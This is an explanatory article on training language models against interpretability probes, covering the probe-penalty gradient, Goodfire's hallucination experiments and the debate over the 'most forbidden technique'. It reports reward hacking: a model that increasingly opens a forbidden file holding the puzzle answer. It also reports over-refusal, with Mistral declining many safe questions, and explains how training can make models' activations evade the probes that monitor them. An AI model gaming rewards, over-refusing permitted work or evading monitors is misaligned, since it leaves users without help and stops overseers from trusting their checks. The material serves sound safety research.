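Suppose a model gives a harmful reply to some request with probability 0.6 and a harmless one otherwise. A probe reads 2 on the harmful reply and 0 on the harmless one, so the penalty, which is the average reading, is 0.6 × 2 = 1.2. Training could halve the penalty by making the harmful reply half as likely, which gives 0.3 × 2 = 0.6. It could also change the activations so that the probe reads only 1 on the same harmful reply, which gives 0.6 × 1 = 0.6, but the model would still give that reply with probability 0.6.

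For a small change in the weights, the two effects add up according to the product rule:

change in average reading = (change in probability) × reading + probability × (change in reading)

The gradient that Fel and colleagues derive for a probe penalty has the same two terms. With all slopes taken with respect to the model's weights,

gradient = average of [penalty × slope of ln(probability of the reply)] + average of [slope of the penalty on that reply]

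Training computes it like this:

1. Sample several replies to a prompt from the model.
2. Run a reader over each reply. The reader can be the model itself or another one. Apply the probe at every token, turn each score into a penalty, and add the penalties up, counting later tokens for less if desired.
3. For the first term, multiply each reply's total penalty by the slope of the logarithm of its probability. A step against this slope makes heavily penalised replies rarer. The logarithm appears because sampling already picks each reply in proportion to its probability p, and p times the slope of ln p is the slope of p.
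4. For the second term, hold the text of the reply fixed and compute how the penalty on it changes with the weights. A step against this slope lowers the score of text that the model has already written.

The first term uses the probe's score as a reward, much like a grade from a human judge. The second passes a gradient through the probe into the activations it reads. A developer can drop the second term by treating the score as a constant. The activations may still shift during training, because the same weights produce both the text and the activations, but training no longer pushes them directly towards a lower score. If the probe instead reads the activations of a separate, frozen copy of the model as it processes the text, the readings can change only when the text does.

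The gradient through the probe can also improve behaviour, because later layers compute the reply from the activations it changes. Experiments differ in which effect is larger.

### Rewarding a model for correcting itself

Checking facts takes a lot of work, so hallucination is a natural test for probe rewards. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) used probe rewards to train Google's Gemma 3 12B to correct its own false claims. They work at Goodfire, like Fel and colleagues. Their probes read whole activation vectors, unlike the H-neuron classifiers, which read a handful of neurons.

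The researchers used about 20,000 questions that call for long answers on subjects such as law, biology and history. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger model with access to web search, judged the claims in Gemma's answers and later Gemma's attempts to fix them. The researchers then trained four probes to reproduce Gemini's judgements, and used them as follows:

1. One probe marks where each factual claim begins and ends, and a second estimates the probability that the claim is false.
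2. For each claim that looks false, Gemma starts a side conversation in which it decides whether to keep, retract or correct the claim, and writes the retraction or correction.
3. A third probe scores retractions and a fourth scores corrections. The original Gemma also judges in words whether the text is legible and on topic. The reward is the product of these scores, so a high probe score earns little if the text is unreadable.
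4. Reinforcement learning makes highly rewarded responses more likely.

The two reward probes read the activations of the original Gemma as it processed the text, not those of the model being trained, so the gradient had only its first term.

With all the probes running, the trained model produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original. Three effects contributed:

| Effect | Reduction |
|---|---|
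| The model makes fewer false claims to begin with | 10% |
| It makes fewer false claims after corrections appear earlier in the same answer | 35% |
| It corrects or retracts claims that the probes flag | 13% |

Only the first row describes the trained model on its own. The other two need the monitoring probes during use, and the 58% also depends on sampling 32 responses for each flagged claim and picking the best with the reward probes. The original Gemma achieved a roughly 31% reduction when it had the same monitoring probes and inserted its own corrections, so much of the improvement didn't require training.

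The trained model made 63.4 checkable claims per answer, compared with 63.6 before training, so it did not lower its count by claiming less. Gemini compared 1,000 pairs of answers for completeness, clarity, specificity and accuracy, and rated the trained model's answer better in 50.9% of them. Computing the rewards for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,800. The researchers estimate that using Gemini with web search instead would have cost about $344,000.

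The researchers asked Gemma to grade its own corrections and retractions from 1 to 10, and used these grades to choose among 256 candidates. Choosing with the probes instead succeeded nearly 15 percentage points more often. Gemma's activations evidently contained a better ranking than the one it gave when asked. The comparison somewhat favors the probes, though, because they were trained on Gemini's labels.

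Prasad and colleagues also checked whether training had broken the reward probes. The probes picked equally good responses whether they read the original model's activations or the trained model's, although the researchers tested this on only one training run. They conclude that learning to correct mistakes was easier than evading the probe, but say longer training might change this. Gemini both supplied the labels and graded the results, so a consistent mistake could have gone unnoticed. The researchers checked many of its verdicts by hand to guard against this.

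### Discouraging a forbidden shortcut

Prasad and colleagues didn't try passing a gradient through their reward probes. Fel and colleagues compared training with and without such a gradient on a case of reward hacking, in which a model earns a reward without doing the task as intended. They trained Qwen3.5-9B on a puzzle in which it reads numbers from a file and has to combine them into an arithmetic expression that equals a target number. The prompt gives only a range that contains the target. A second file contains the target itself, but the prompt forbids opening it.

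A correct answer earns 1 point on the first attempt, 0.9 on the second, and less after that. Peeking at the forbidden file makes an early success much easier, so it raises the expected reward. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model went from peeking in about 15% of attempts to 100% within ten updates.

The researchers then subtracted a probe penalty from the reward:

1. Let the model attempt the same puzzle 32 times.
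2. Read the activations at layer 19 along a direction associated with cheating, and keep the highest reading from each attempt.
3. Express this peak in standard deviations above or below the average of the 32 attempts.
4. Subtract up to 0.4 points for each standard deviation.

For example, if a model peeks and succeeds on its first attempt, and its highest probe reading is one standard deviation above average, it scores 1 − 0.4 = 0.6 points. A model that succeeds without peeking on its second attempt, with a reading one standard deviation below average, scores 0.9 + 0.4 = 1.3.

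Every version of the penalty nearly eliminated peeking within about ten updates, and by the end the model solved 96% to 98% of the puzzles without peeking. A penalty along a random direction had no such effect. Discarding all the attempts in which the model peeked worked in only one of three runs, perhaps because a discarded attempt neither encourages nor discourages peeking.

The probe's accuracy fell much further when training used a gradient through its score. The researchers ran a fixed set of texts written by the original model through the trained models and measured the original probe's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on forbidden and permitted actions. It started at 0.98. After 150 updates with the gradient, it was 0.57, barely better than guessing. Without the gradient, it stayed between 0.87 and 0.90. A newly trained linear probe reached 0.97 or more in all cases.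 The two kinds of training produced equally honest behaviour on the puzzle, so a developer who looked only at behaviour would not have noticed that one of them had made the original probe nearly useless.

Probe-penalised training on the number puzzles also reduced peeking on chess puzzles, which the models had never seen in training. The original model opened a forbidden file containing the best move in 30% of chess puzzles and solved 26% honestly. The trained models opened it in at most 0.4% and solved 48% to 71% honestly. The 71% came from the version in which a separate model with fixed weights did the reading. According to the set-up, that model was Qwen3.6-35B, which is much larger than the model being trained, so its size, as well as its fixed weights, might explain the advantage.

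The researchers defined "honest" loosely for the number puzzles. They counted any solution reached without peeking, including one that exploited the fact that the target was always the lowest number in the range. The penalty stopped the one shortcut it was built to detect, but the model could still learn another. The chess result is better evidence of a general change, since the chess puzzles had no such pattern.

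The experiment shows how probe penalties affect a model and its probes, but finding this fault didn't require internal readings. The record of the model's actions also shows when it opens a file, so a developer could subtract points for that without a probe. The experiment didn't include this simpler penalty as a baseline.

### A penalty that passes through the probe

In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, Libon and colleagues (2026) took the opposite approach and relied entirely on the gradient through the probe. They started with two chat models that comply with most harmful requests, Mistral 7B and a version of Llama 3 8B from which they had removed the direction that produces refusals (abliteration).

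They trained a probe to separate 750 harmful answers from 750 harmless ones, using the activations at layer 19. At each step, the model wrote new replies, and training minimised

loss = average over tokens of max(0, 1 + z) + β × drift

Here z is the probe's score, which is positive for text the probe classifies as harmful. The drift term measures how far the model's predictions on ordinary instructions have moved from the original model's, and β sets its weight. A token with a score of 2 adds 3 to the loss, and a token with a score of −1 or lower adds nothing.

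With a fixed probe, the probe's part of the loss fell to zero, but the models remained harmful. Their replies still averaged above 0.40 on StrongREJECT, an automatic grader that rates how much usable harmful content a reply contains on a scale from 0 to 1. This happened because training had moved the activations for both harmful and harmless replies across the probe's boundary without bringing the two groups closer to each other.

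Suppose, for example, that every harmful token scores 2 and every harmless token scores −2. If training lowers all scores by 4, they become −2 and −6. Both are below −1, so the loss is zero, but the scores are still 4 apart. A new probe with its boundary at −4 would separate the two kinds of token just as well as before.

Libon and colleagues addressed this by continuing to train the probe. After every update to the model, they ran the same labelled answers through it and adjusted the probe to the new activations. In the example, the boundary moves to −4 and the harmful tokens score 2 again, so the shift no longer lowers the loss. To lower the loss permanently, the model has to change how its own replies differ from harmless ones. With the probe updated this way, harmfulness fell substantially in both models, while their scores on general benchmarks stayed close to the original. Training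 a new probe from scratch at every step worked about as well.

The researchers also used a set of 16 probes, counting a token as harmful if any one probe classified it as harmful. This reduced the abliterated Llama's harmfulness further at the same level of general ability. In a separate experiment, they trained Qwen3-14B against probes for dishonesty and tested whether it would contradict its stated beliefs under pressure. Its honesty score rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with continuously updated single probes and to 0.75 with sets of 16 linear probes. When asked for an article proving that Tyrannosaurus rex never existed, the original model invented whistleblowers, while a trained version replied that the animal was real.

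The trained models almost never refused harmful requests outright. Asked how to make a bomb, one described a "bomb" dish and gave a recipe for chicken fajitas. Others wrote programs with the important parts missing, and a large share of the replies, especially from Mistral, were broken text. The probe penalises signs of harm but doesn't specify what a good answer looks like, a limitation the researchers acknowledge. The training did withstand abliteration better than ordinary refusals, since abliteration changed the trained models' harmfulness by at most 0.07 but raised the standard Llama's from 0.09 to 0.76.

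The title's claim about monitorability is based on results from new probes. After training, a new linear probe separated harmful from harmless answers with an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.90, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 for the original models. For dishonesty, the AUROC was 0.98 to 0.99 after training and 0.99 for the original models. Results were similar after training against a fixed probe, so an auditor with labelled examples could have found harmfulness in those activations even though the training probe no longer detected it. However, the main test measured the models' representations of a fixed set of labelled answers, so it doesn't establish that a probe would recognise every harmful reply the trained models might write themselves.

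### Reading the text with a copy of the original model

Fel and colleagues repeated the harmfulness experiment with the same two models, data and drift term, but replaced the probe loss with a reward. They ran each reply through a copy of the original model and measured the copy's activations along the difference of means between harmful and safe answers. They penalized each token based on the harm that followed it in the reply. No gradient could pass through these readings, because the copy's weights never changed.

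From each training run, they considered only versions that kept at least 95% of the original model's general ability and answered at least 80% of a set of safe questions that sound dangerous, which tests for excessive caution. Of these, they chose the version with the least harmful replies. They did not use the "Other safe questions" in the table to make this choice.

| Model | Training | Harmfulness | Safe questions answered | Other safe questions answered | Original probe (AUROC) |
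|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | none | 0.70 | 98% | 91% | 0.87 |
| Mistral | probe loss, updated probe | 0.16 | 98% | 91% | 0.64 |
| Mistral | reward from original copy | 0.01 | 80% | 67% | 0.84 |
| Llama | none | 0.71 | 98% | 89% | 0.87 |
| Llama | probe loss, updated probe | 0.19 | 90% | 86% | 0.52 |
| Llama | reward from original copy | 0.01 | 86% | 81% | 0.85 |

The reward nearly eliminated harmful replies and left the original probe almost intact. The probe loss did neither, and no strength of it brought harmfulness below 0.15 within the limits the researchers had set. They describe the reward's side effect as a few more refusals. That is fair for Llama, but Mistral ended up refusing a third of the safe questions that had not been used to choose the version. The selection rule also favours cautious methods, since it allows up to 20% refusals and then compares versions only on harmfulness.

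Libon and colleagues found "frozen" probes ineffective, while Fel and colleagues recommend a "frozen" reader. These results are compatible because the two groups use the word differently. Libon and colleagues froze the probe's weights but applied the probe to the changing activations of the model in training, so training can lower a reply's score by changing its activations. Fel and colleagues froze the entire model that does the reading, so the score depends only on the text, and training has to change the text to lower it.

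| Whose activations | Probe or direction | Gradient through the score | Harmful replies | Original probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model in training | fixed | yes | remain common | fails |
| Model in training | updated | yes | less common | fails |
| Model in training | updated | no | rare | works |
| Original copy | fixed | no | rare | works |

The third row suggests that the gradient matters more than the frozen copy. In this version, Fel and colleagues recomputed the direction on the model being trained after every update but used the reading only as a reward. Harmfulness in Mistral again fell to 0.01, and the original probe kept an AUROC of 0.84. When they used the probe itself as a reward instead of the difference of means, it also kept an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.86.

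In another control, meant to isolate the effect of the gradient, the researchers started with a loss that reached the model only through the probabilities of its words, then added the penalty on the model's own activations. The original probe's AUROC fell from 0.82 to 0.67 in Mistral and from 0.84 to 0.74 in Llama. Each of these harmfulness results comes from a single run, but the direction is the same in both models and in the number puzzles.

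When Mistral was trained with the reward from the frozen copy, the difference of means rotated by about 50 degrees, but the original probe still worked. The probe works as long as the two kinds of text stay on the correct sides of its boundary, which they can do even if the direction between their averages changes.

Separating the two meanings of "frozen" leaves some disagreement. Both groups find that a new linear probe works after training through the old one. Libon and colleagues count this as preserved monitorability, and it is a success at the second level of the five-level scale for monitors. Fel and colleagues stress the failure at the first level, which matters more to a developer who has no fresh labels for training a new probe. The main comparison by Fel and colleagues also used a single updated probe, not the set of 16 that gave Libon and colleagues their best results with Llama.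 Neither group compared the two methods on honesty, where the result could be different.

Honesty is harder to probe with a frozen copy of the original model. When the copy processes a finished reply, its activations depend on the reply's words and on what the copy has learned, and contain nothing about the internals of the model in training. The probe is therefore a grader of outputs that takes little compute, which may be why it is hard to evade through the activations. It can recognise instructions for a weapon because the harm is in the text, but it would have more trouble distinguishing a lie from an honest mistake written in the same words. A probe on the activations of the model in training might tell them apart, but training can change those activations.

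A frozen copy doesn't prevent other ways of gaming the reward. When Fel and colleagues trained for longer, the replies turned into long moral lectures or repeated refusals, which the probe scored as harmless. Longer training through the probe made the original probe unreliable. After 400 updates, its AUROC in Mistral was 0.30, meaning that it usually ranked harmful answers as safer than safe ones. A new linear probe still reached an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.87.

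### The dispute over training on internals

These experiments address an older argument about whether developers should train on interpretability readings. In 2025, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz called doing so "the most forbidden technique". His concern, in Libon and colleagues' summary, is that models may learn to evade the tools used to audit them without behaving any better. *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's shorter version from 2022: "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." Because a detector misses some bad reasoning, penalising what it catches favours both models that reason better and models whose bad reasoning it misses.

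Critics argue that training on a probe makes its readings weaker evidence. If developers train only on outputs, they can use a probe as an independent test. Once they have trained on the probe, a reading that shows no fault may mean either that the fault is gone or that the probe can no longer detect it. Critics also argue that companies have a commercial incentive to use a method that makes visible faults disappear, whether or not anyone has checked what happened inside the model.

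Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, argued in February 2026 that training on a probe's reading deserves study, and Libon and colleagues agree. He says some goals are hard to specify through outputs, such as doing the right thing for the right reason, or behaving well even when no one seems to be watching. Since all training optimises an imperfect measure of what developers want, he sees no reason in principle to allow measures of behaviour but forbid measures of internals. He also doubts that interpretability is yet good enough to serve as the independent test that critics want to protect. If linear probes stop working, nonlinear probes or other tools may still work. He leaves open whether developers should use the results of this research in their most advanced models.

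The fixed-probe experiment supports Mowshowitz's concern, since the loss reached zero while the harmful behaviour continued. The reward experiments support Nanda's view that the details matter, because the original probes kept working much better when no gradient passed through the score. But Nanda's guess about one of those details, whether to keep retraining the probe, conflicts with Libon and colleagues' remedy. He is more worried about probes that developers keep retraining, because repeated updates push the model to become unreadable by any such probe. If the probe stays fixed, he expects a new one would probably still work afterwards.

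So far, the language-model results don't support the worry about retraining. New linear probes worked nearly as well after training against updated probes as before, and in Fel and colleagues' longer run they still worked after 400 updates. The only warning sign was that a few later layers became harder to read when Libon and colleagues retrained the probe from scratch every time. But most of these runs lasted only 50 updates, and the models had seven to fourteen billion weights. In the small artificial network that Fel and colleagues used to study erasure, frequent updates eventually led to a code that linear probes couldn't read. Researchers also worry that a more capable model might deliberately evade its monitors, which these experiments weren't designed to test.

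Fel and colleagues reply to the critics that ordinary training already threatens monitors indirectly, for example when developers adjust rewards after noticing a hack. They argue that the kinds of circumvention they found follow predictable patterns and that suitable new probes can detect them, so developers can study and perhaps control them. They say it is an open question whether this holds for the largest models. Goodfire, their employer, promotes "intentional design", in which developers work out what each piece of training data would teach a model and intervene on what it learns. Libon and colleagues' paper is therefore useful as evidence from outside the company, and it supports the narrower claim that training through a probe need not make a concept unreadable.

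*Don't you mean the most conditionally forbidden technique* proposes a compromise in which developers could train on interpretability readings but would have to keep the version from before this training, run their safety evaluations on it, and make it as widely available as the new one. They would trust the new version no more than the old. This would preserve a model whose internals nobody has optimised against, which auditors could use to check for faults that existed before the training. The old version would not reveal faults that arose during the training, such as the broken text and moral lectures in the harmfulness experiments. Those faults were visible in the outputs, but finding one that was not would require testing the new version.
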